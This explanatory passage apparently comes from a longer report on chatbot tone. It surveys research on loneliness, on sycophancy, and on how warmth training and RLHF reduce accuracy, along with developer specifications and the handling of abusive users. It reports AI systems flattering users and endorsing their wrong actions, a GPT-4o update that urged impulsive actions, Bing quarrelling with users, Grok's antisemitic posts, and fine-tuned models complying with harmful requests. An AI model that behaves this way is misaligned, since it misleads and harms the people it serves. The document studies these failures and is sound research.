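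In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 web addresses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03), a difference that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their general mood did not improve.

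Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said they had previously asked relatives or colleagues for help. A chatbot may therefore reduce human contact by being useful, whatever its tone.

This trial's results are also uncertain because participants knew which group they were in, and someone paid up to $80 to stop using AI may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly. More of the one-day group also dropped out (26%, against 14% of the two-week group). Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16, but only 442 people answered that survey.

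Zhao and colleagues did not find that heavier daily users benefited more from stopping, though people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. If time spent with AI steadily made people lonelier, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most. The finding on daily use makes it more plausible that loneliness led to heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial, at least in part.

Flattery may affect users more than other aspects of a chatbot's manner, which have weak effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found in a three-week experiment that people who talked to a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions.

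### Insults from machines

Very few experiments have tested how people react when a machine insults them, and the best-known ones are small, short and use robots. Roth and colleagues (2019) had 40 people play a strategy game repeatedly against a humanoid robot that either encouraged or disparaged them, and those it disparaged scored lower. In an experiment by Spatola and colleagues (2018), by contrast, people did better on an attention test when watched by a robot that had treated them with contempt. A hostile observer might improve concentration on a simple task and impair reasoning on a harder one, but two small experiments with different tasks can't establish that.

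They also don't measure what matters most to someone running an assistant, such as whether an insult still bothers the user the next day or makes him less willing to ask for help. Kirk's trial is the closest evidence for chatbots. Participants could say goodbye to the model at the end, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. However, the coldest version was distant and formal and did not insult anyone.

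A business therefore can't look up how much harm an abusive reply is likely to do. It still has good reason to prevent them, because users are entitled to basic respect and the Replika reviews described earlier show that many object strongly to harassment.

### Whether people copy a chatbot's way of talking

People pick up a chatbot's words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since expanded) describes an experiment with 496 adults. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their plan before they collected data. Participants played a picture-guessing game by text with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described nine new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present.

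Participants used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. The synonym each person saw was chosen at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 participants (3%) had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

The researchers examined 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes to see whether this happens outside the laboratory. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used often, rose to about 44% above the level the researchers estimated it would have reached without ChatGPT. It later fell to 15% below that level, after the word became known as a sign of AI writing and newer models used it less.

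These findings don't show that a rude chatbot makes its users rude. Unlike choosing "mug" over "cup", insulting someone has social consequences. The fall in the use of "delve" also suggests that people drop a habit once they realise how it makes them look. The experiment tested people only minutes after the game, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

Evidence about children's manners is even thinner. Hiniker and colleagues (2021) taught 22 children aged 5 to 10 to say a nonsense word, "bungo", to make a talking cartoon character on a tablet speak faster. Many of the children later tried the word on a parent, but few used it with a researcher. They could evidently carry a habit from a machine to a person and judge who would find it funny. Saying a playful word is very different from ordering an assistant around, so the study doesn't show that children who are curt with an assistant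 become curt with people.

### Why teenagers may be more vulnerable

Developmental psychologists give reasons to expect stronger effects in adolescence. Sensitivity to acceptance and rejection rises in the early teens, while self-control continues to develop into the twenties. A flattering or mocking reply may therefore affect a 13-year-old more than a 40-year-old, and the 13-year-old may find it harder to close the app. Teenagers are also still learning to handle disagreement and repair friendships, and a companion that always agrees gives them no practice.

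The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents states that teenagers are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a chatbot tells them. It also warns that simulated relationships could interfere with real ones.

These are only reasons to expect a difference, and the trials provide little evidence of whether one exists. In Fang's trial, older participants became slightly more dependent on the chatbot than younger ones, but a trend among adults may not extend to 14-year-olds. In Kirk's sample of UK adults, younger people were more likely to have used AI for companionship or emotional support. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so someone 20 years younger had odds about 50% higher.

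Participants in Fang's trial also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, while the young people in the Common Sense survey spent about an hour with AI on the days they used it. Even if teenagers react as adults do, the trial could miss the effects of that much use.

### Benefits that young people report

Most children say they use chatbots for help with homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious (Chatterjee, 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*). In a 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental-health advice from AI, and roughly nine in ten of them said it had helped. Their answers don't prove the advice was good, because people also like flattery. But even ordinary advice could be valuable to a teenager who would otherwise have told nobody.

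Crossmap News reports that most respondents with an AI companion in the Young Life survey said they could open up to it more easily than to some friends or family members. This could be good or bad. For example, a boy who first describes his panic attacks to a chatbot may find the words to tell his mother, or he may feel he no longer needs to.

*Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment with a hopeful result. Researchers asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and the AI's supportive manner did not leave them disappointed with how it went. A developer could build on this by having an assistant help teenagers plan what to say to a parent or teacher.

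Gault reports that in most countries, young people with AI friends most often rated the relationship as medium quality, though almost half in Australia rated it as high quality, compared with only 12% in Poland. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped users feel heard. Some of the disagreement with less favorable findings on loneliness probably comes from timing, since users can feel relief straight after a chat but be no better, or slightly worse, months later.

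### What remains untested in minors

None of these trials was designed to study minors. Hardly any experiments have tested how under-18s react when a chatbot insults them, coldly refuses a request or engages in romantic roleplay with them, and none have tested whether years of using companion chatbots changes how they make friends.

Some of these experiments would be unethical, such as one that assigned 13-year-olds to an abusive or sexual chatbot. Trials of ordinary chatbots are possible, but they need parental consent, which tends to exclude children who hide their use from their parents. Children under 13 are also not supposed to have accounts on the most popular services.

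Trials can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a serious crisis affects 1 teenager in 10,000 over the course of a trial, and a chatbot doubles that risk. Researchers would need about 235,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A trial of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it, even though such a chatbot could harm thousands of people if tens of millions used it. For harms this rare, investigators have to rely on chat logs, incident reports and individual cases.

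Teenagers who have never used a chatbot are also becoming hard to find, so a trial that introduces one may attract an unusual group. Zhao's method avoids this by taking AI away from people who already use it. With parental consent, researchers could try this with teenagers, perhaps during a school holiday so that nobody loses help with coursework. A company adding a protection for minors could also run a trial by giving it to a randomly chosen half of teenage accounts a few weeks early and comparing the two groups. No child would get a worse chatbot than the current one, though it would be wrong to delay an urgent fix to make the comparison.

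## Deciding how blunt and how warm the assistant should be

A business has to choose its assistant's default tone before it can measure how that tone affects anyone. An assistant can probably be both kind and truthful, though people often assume they must choose between the two. In the experiments so far, training a model to be friendly seems to make it somewhat less accurate, and agreeing with users does clearer harm. None of these experiments suggests that rudeness would help with either problem.

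### What happened when researchers made models friendlier

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions not to change the meaning or the facts. The warmer style used empathy, informal language, words like "we", and phrases that validate the user.

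The researchers asked each model questions with known answers before and after the training. Before it, the models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the model and the subject. Afterwards, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models will confirm that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and treat the idea as plausible.

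The gap between the warm and the original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

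A warm model would therefore make about 12 more mistakes than the original in 100 questions from sad users. Users' anger or happiness made no significant difference. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages and seems to describe the worst combinations of model and question.

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

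Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. An earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), made this comparison with only two models, and adding GPT-4o did not change the conclusion.

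Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect on accuracy than training for it. But when the user held a mistaken belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B.

### How much of the damage comes from warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations caused much of the damage. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with the replies rewritten to be warm. If warmth were the whole problem, training on the original replies should have done little harm.

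| Test (change in score, out of 100) | Llama, plain / warm | Qwen, plain / warm | DeepSeek, plain / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

The plain replies did at least as much harm as the warm ones in most of these comparisons. The honesty scores are erratic, probably in part because that test has only 125 questions. Shi and colleagues blame the harm on a mismatch between long, casual conversations and tests that mostly ask a single factual question.

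This is a serious objection to the Oxford study, whose neutral versions had also been rewritten. Making replies direct and concise may improve accuracy, which could have hidden some of the damage caused by the conversations themselves. But the objection is weakened by differences in training. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, on models with about 8 billion parameters, which are easier to damage than the much larger ones in the Oxford team's neutral comparison. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would be the best way to settle the disagreement, but neither team did so.

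Shi and colleagues' next experiment gives some support to both sides. When they used a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the damage disappeared, as their explanation predicts. They made two versions of this set, one in which every reply was warm and one in which the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm where users tend to seek agreement, and warm for emotional support.

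On the honesty test, the models trained to be always warm scored 27, 22 and 55 out of 100, while those with a varied tone scored 42, 51 and 62. But the warm models did as well or better on common misconceptions, and got the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. Varying the tone did little to reduce sycophancy. The share of answers in which Llama resisted the user's view rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

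Warmth training therefore probably reduces accuracy somewhat, but by less than the average of 7.4 points if the training conversations contributed to the drop. Most businesses adjust tone through a prompt instead, and the effect of that is unpredictable. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm at all times, its general-knowledge score fell from 73 to 62. Telling it to be warm only on emotional subjects avoided that drop. The first instruction raised Llama's mathematics score from 39 to 65, perhaps because a longer prompt encouraged it to work step by step, but cut its medical reasoning score from 43 to 22. A business that adds "be warm and caring" to a prompt should check its assistant's answers before and after the change.

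### Agreement does more harm than a friendly tone

The warm replies in the Oxford study were friendlier than the originals, but they also validated the user more. "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" is only friendly, whereas "you were right to be angry" is a judgement that may be false.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models requests for personal advice and counted how often each one endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

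In one of the milder examples, reported by The Decoder, a user asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The answer was formal and a little stiff, so a filter for gushing language would probably have missed it.

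Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. Each participant considered a dispute and received replies that either endorsed their side or disapproved of it. The table compares the two groups.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
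| Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own past dispute, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat is the most realistic and has the smallest effects. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants whose side the AI had endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

The first experiment separates agreement from tone. Half of the participants read a reply in a warm, human-like style, and half read one in a neutral, machine-like style. Within each half, the reply either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Endorsement did about as much harm in a flat tone as in a friendly one, so a business can't fix a sycophantic assistant by making it sound less friendly.

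These experiments had no group that received a neutral reply or no advice, because the researchers found that people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from endorsement making them less willing. Both explanations support candour, but they imply different estimates of how much a flattering assistant harms someone who would otherwise have asked nobody.

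Together, the two lines of research suggest that candour conflicts with agreement much more than with politeness. Warmth matters mainly because it can make a model more likely to agree with users. The model presumably learned this tendency from the writing of people who often softened the truth to spare someone's feelings. A reply can still be both warm and candid, as in "That must have been a horrible evening, and I think you owe her an apology."

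Users can't be relied on to notice when a reply is flattering. Participants rated endorsing and critical replies as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026), but they rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. A business that picks a tone by asking customers which they prefer will therefore tend to pick the more flattering one.

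### How a push for accuracy can make an assistant cold

The obvious remedy for flattery is to instruct the assistant to put accuracy first. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested what else this instruction does. Their example is a user who believes the Earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated him for saying so. An assistant that agrees with him is sycophantic. One that lectures him on physics and ignores the humiliation is accurate but treats him badly. A good assistant tells him that the Earth is round and acknowledges that being mocked by friends is painful.

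The researchers ran 500 simulated conversations with each of eight recent models. Another model played a user who sent five messages and pressed for a particular answer, and a third judged the transcript. Of the 500 conversations, 390 mainly tested whether the assistant became sycophantic. The other 110 mainly tested whether it acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and left decisions to the user. The table lists failures of the second test as "dismissive", though they include exaggerating the user's feelings as well as ignoring them.

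| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: dismissive | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy-first prompt made all eight models less sycophantic but more dismissive, though in three of them the increase in dismissiveness could have been chance. The new dismissiveness was often severe. About half the cases affected the whole reply or recurred after the user had repeated his concern, whereas most of the remaining sycophancy was limited to a single clause.

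Part of the coldness came from the prompt, which asked for a neutral style as well as accuracy. But a plain three-sentence request for accuracy also made three of the four models more dismissive, and two of the four got worse even when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

The third prompt kept the rules about holding a position under pressure and added specific guidance on recognising what the user had disclosed. In the four models tested with it, sycophancy fell by roughly half or more and dismissive replies stayed as rare as before. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote this prompt to score well on their own rules, so a business can expect smaller gains in ordinary use. The result still shows that a model can improve on both measures at once.

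In 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited, the assistant's first reply was sound and it gave way later, usually because the user insisted without offering new evidence. An instruction about candour should cover the second and third time a user objects, and should also allow for users who turn out to be right. No model in these conversations failed to update when the user produced good evidence.

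### How developers write the choice down

OpenAI's Model Spec treats tone as a "guideline" that context can override. OpenAI explained in February 2025 that it puts as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic. In its example, the model avoids profanity by default, but a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some.

The October 2025 version limits this freedom by not letting customisation in OpenAI's own products override anything above the guideline level. A ChatGPT user can choose a sarcastic personality, but this should not make the model less truthful, because truthfulness ranks above that level.

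Rules that depend on context are hard to apply in borderline cases. In August 2026, ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's behaviour while chatting with a TechRadar writer about an animated series. He had typed "God damn" earlier but nothing stronger. Colleagues had noticed the same habit, and he found two Reddit threads about it. Asking a chatbot to play a pirate clearly invites swearing, but people will disagree about whether "God damn" does. A bank or a school should not leave this to the model. It can put "do not swear, even if the user does" in the system prompt.

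Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining values than on ranking instructions. Under it, Claude should be tactful but should not tell even the white lies most people consider polite. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. A business that deploys Claude can restrict or change its style, but cannot direct it to demean users in ways they would not want. This minimum standard of civility protects users from the business as well as from the model.

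xAI has gone furthest in permitting offence, in the Grok instructions that preceded the antisemitic posts of July 2025. The difference from the other two companies is smaller than it looks, since all three want a model that will state unwelcome facts. But an instruction to state facts that may offend someone is much narrower than permission to offend, and a model may not reliably distinguish them.

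Some instructions set a relationship instead of a tone. TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals* takes its title from an OpenAI persona, which also told the model to "feel no obligation to be subservient". The September 2026 article is mainly about six incidents in which OpenAI's models acted against people's intentions, so it covers little about how ChatGPT treats ordinary users. But the wording does show that asking a model to act as an equal is ambiguous. An equal could be a colleague who points out a flaw in the plan, or one who tells the user to fix it himself. A business that wants the first should describe that behaviour directly.

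### Letting users choose a personality

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality seems to avoid the problem of finding one tone for everybody. Users who find warmth irritating can pick a drier personality, and those who want encouragement can pick a more encouraging one. According to TechStory, OpenAI introduced a set of personalities for ChatGPT in late 2025, partly to make it seem less like a "sycophantic robot".

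When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again and made GPT-5 warmer. The complaints were good evidence that people notice tone and become attached to it, but weaker evidence that the older tone was better for them, since OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o flattered users too much.

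One drawback of personalities is that training for one can affect the others. TechStory reports that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and ogres in professional conversations, and that OpenAI traced it to the "Nerdy" personality. That habit was harmless, but the experiments on narrow fine-tuning described earlier suggest that contempt or sarcasm could spread the same way.

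The other drawback is that the choice of tone can affect the accuracy of the answers. A user who selects a supportive personality probably wants kinder wording, not approval of a bad investment, but he may get both if warmth makes the model more likely to agree. A company that offers personalities should therefore test each one with the same factual questions and the same bad plans. The substance of the answers should match, even if one opens with a joke and another with sympathy. Settings for users under 18 need stricter limits.

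### The case for an assistant willing to offend

There is a reasonable case for bluntness. Many professionals want criticism without padding, and a warning surrounded by compliments is easy to miss. If someone is about to send investors a forecast with a serious error, the assistant should point out the error first. Some true statements will offend somebody however politely the assistant puts them, and an assistant trained to avoid all offence would have to omit them. Supporters of bluntness often add that constant politeness makes users suspect they are being managed.

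Pulipaka and colleagues' results seem at first to support this view. Under the ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the eight models, failing in 26.2% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy. It was also the most dismissive, at 26.4%, compared with no more than 5.5% for any other model.

However, GPT-6 Astra's results weaken the argument. It was dismissive in only 0.9% of conversations and sycophantic in 27.4%, which is close enough to Grok's rate of sycophancy that the difference could be chance. Coldness therefore doesn't explain why Astra resisted pressure as well as Grok did, and the least sycophantic models can evidently differ greatly in how they treat people.

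Bluntness is different from rudeness. "The forecast double-counts March, so the total is wrong" is blunt. Adding "which anyone competent would have caught" makes it rude, tells the user nothing more about the forecast, and may lead him to defend himself instead of correcting the mistake. The neutral models in the Oxford study kept their accuracy and were direct and unemotional but not insulting, so the study doesn't support making an assistant rude.

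Fairness is also an argument against making the assistant harsh by default. A user can choose a harsh friend and knows how to take him, but someone who opens a company's support chat has not chosen its tone, and may be ill, grieving or 14 years old. Offering harshness only on request lets users who like it have it without subjecting everyone else to it.

For most assistants, a sensible default is therefore to be civil, moderately warm and firm about facts, and to give harsher feedback on request. Vague instructions are a poor way to get this, because words like "honest" and "supportive" can each cover several behaviours. The table gives more specific replacements.

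| Vague instruction | Likely side effect | More specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Be brutally honest" | Insults, exaggerated criticism | "State the most serious problem first, and explain how to fix it" |
| "Always be supportive" | Approval of bad plans | "Acknowledge what the user says he feels. Judge his plan separately" |
| "Never back down" | Stubbornness | "Change your answer if the user gives new evidence, but not because he repeats himself" |
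| "Be positive about users' work" | Unearned praise | "Praise only specific things that are good, and say why" |
| "Put accuracy first" | Ignoring distress | "Correct the mistake, and respond to anything personal the user has told you" |

These are starting points, and a business would need to test them on its own model. Warmth should also vary with the subject, as it did in the better-performing of Shi and colleagues' prompts for GPT-4o mini. A user who asks for a tax deadline needs a date. If he adds that he missed last year's deadline because his father was dying, one sentence of sympathy is appropriate, but the assistant must still give the correct date.

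### When the user is abusive

Some users will eventually insult the assistant. A business should first decide what counts as abuse, since a filter for swear words will mostly catch frustrated people. "This is f\*\*\*ing ridiculous, I've been charged twice" is a complaint about a bill. "You're a worthless piece of junk" is an insult, though the person may still need help. Pages of violent or sexual degradation with no request in them belong in a separate category, and a threat against a real person is a safety matter, whatever its tone.

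**Returning insults.** Returning a user's insults is a bad default, because one hostile reply makes the next more likely, as in Bing's quarrels with its users. The assistant also can't tell from a single insult whether the user is joking. Some people would enjoy being insulted back, though, and among friends it can be a sign of affection. If a user asks for banter or a roast, the assistant can join in, and it should stop when the user stops.

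When a user is angry, the assistant should normally stay civil and answer the question, because the user usually has a problem to solve. If a customer writes, "Where's my refund, you useless machine?", the assistant can reply, "It went out on Tuesday and should reach your account by Friday. I'm sorry it has taken this long." It doesn't need to comment on the insult, since a lecture about manners would delay the answer and probably start an argument.

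It is less clear whether hostility makes the answers themselves worse. In the Oxford study, anger did not significantly widen the accuracy gap between warm and original models. Shi and colleagues placed 1,664 test questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. General-knowledge scores never improved and sometimes fell by up to 5 points. Medical reasoning scores fell more. The untrained Llama model's score dropped from 43 to 29 across the emotional versions, partly because it sometimes replied with crisis-support information instead of answering the question.

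These users were upset about their own lives and did not attack the model, so the results apply only loosely to abuse. The earlier experiment by Quan and Chen, in which ChatGPT gave less engaged replies to rude users, is more relevant. It suggests that a business should check whether angry customers, who often have the most urgent problems, get shorter or less complete answers.

**Setting a limit.** If the user keeps insulting the assistant and no longer asks for anything, the assistant can set a limit once: "I can keep helping with the refund, but I won't respond to insults." This way it objects to the behaviour without judging the user's character, and lets him know how to continue. After that, it should answer any real question and ignore the insults. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to set boundaries with users who are malicious or persistently abusive.

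The assistant should not claim that a user's insults have hurt it. Nobody knows whether a language model can be hurt, so the claim may be false. It could also make a lonely or anxious user feel guilty for days, or encourage a cruel one.

**Ending the chat.** In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end a conversation, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. In tests, Claude showed what Anthropic called a "pattern of apparent distress" when users persisted with harmful requests, and it tended to end such conversations when it could, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations*. Anthropic described the affected chats as "extreme edge cases" that most users would never encounter.

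The evidence of distress is hard to interpret because a model trained on human writing will produce the language of distress in situations where people would be distressed, whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic's policy is easier to defend as a precaution. Ending a rare abusive chat does little harm to the user, provided that he can start another, and it prevents some suffering if the model does feel something.

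Ending a conversation is riskier when the user is in danger. Anthropic instructed Claude not to do so if the user may be about to harm themselves or someone else, and it works with Throughline, a crisis-support provider, on how Claude responds to such messages. This exception is essential because people in crisis can be abusive, and being cut off could confirm their belief that nobody will listen. But it works only if the model detects the crisis, and models still miss subtle signs of suicidal thinking. An assistant should therefore check the whole conversation for signs of danger before ending it, and its closing message should include a way to reach a person.

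Ending a chat can do more harm in customer service than on Claude's website, because a bank's customer may be left unable to report a stolen card. The bank should transfer the customer to a member of staff or offer another way to report the theft. It should also warn the employee who takes over, because what the customer says next can hurt that person.

**Banning the user.** The 12 November 2026 version of Anthropic's usage policy covers people who return under a second account after a ban, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. A provider could also ban users for prolonged cruelty to an assistant, in case the model can suffer, to keep abuse out of later training data, or because the provider thinks cruelty becomes a habit.

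There is little evidence that insulting a chatbot makes someone crueller to other people, and no experiment described so far shows it. A rule against cruelty to the assistant could also apply to novelists writing a violent scene, researchers testing how the assistant handles abuse, and people who would rather shout at a machine than at their families. Enforcing it would mean examining private conversations, often ones that users wrote at their worst. A provider that adopts such a rule should define cruelty as persistent abuse with no other purpose, warn the user before acting, and have a person read the conversation before closing the account.

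## Training tone and refusal into a model

A system prompt can only adjust habits that a model already has. The developer creates those habits in training, and each training method can go wrong in its own way. The developer first fine-tunes the model on example replies, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust it to write replies that score higher. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several scores at this second stage, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

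### Fine-tuning on example dialogues

The example replies set the model's default tone. If they are consistently polite, the model tends to be polite even on subjects the examples never mention.

Fine-tuning on dialogues seems to shape a model's character mainly by making it more polite. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They pushed the model's internal activity towards a trait and measured how much its replies changed. After fine-tuning on dialogues, pushes towards rudeness had less effect. Pushes towards malice and sycophancy weakened only in the next stage, when the model learned from comparisons of better and worse replies, so polite examples evidently don't teach a model to disagree with users.

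Fine-tuning can also change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change, as with the emergent misalignment described earlier. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data meant to make it either sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. On a standard set of harmful requests, the sycophantic version complied with 8% and the fact-inventing version with 61%. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for tone should therefore repeat the refusal tests.

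### Rewarding the replies that people prefer

Writing an ideal reply takes time, and it doesn't show the model which mistakes are worst. It is quicker to have people compare two replies to the same message. The developer then trains a reward model to predict their choices, usually with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a one-point lead gives 73%.

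If raters like agreement, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though the resulting scores also favoured truthful replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that raters may prefer a reply that feels supportive, or may share the user's mistake.

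Training then magnifies the preference. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of training in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Suppose that before this training a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that agreeing replies score one point more than corrections. Agreement rises to about 40% with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2, although the raters' preference hasn't changed.

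Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this fault, using factual questions in which the user states or hints at a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring reply from sets of different sizes. Larger sets made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends on the question.

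Raters' bias toward agreeable replies may be weaker than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal (15.8% and 14.3%). Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

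Preferences in the data depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these comparisons, so a weak preference in the data could still produce a strong one in a chatbot.

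### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The person rating the reply also wrote the message it answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worst under this arrangement, because someone who holds a false belief is judging the reply that corrects it.

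Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is plausible, but the company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that was nearly worthless as a check for flattery because people tend to rate flattering replies highly. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these concerns and launched the update.

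By Sunday the model's flattery was clearly a problem. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of it, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was faster, but the flattery came from training, so OpenAI could remove it only by replacing the model.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, also conceded that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

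Training is only one source of sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make it worse in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect in a controlled test of 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, so these figures may not match real products. Still, a developer who tests an assistant only with memory off could miss much of its sycophancy.

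### Scoring refusals with small rules

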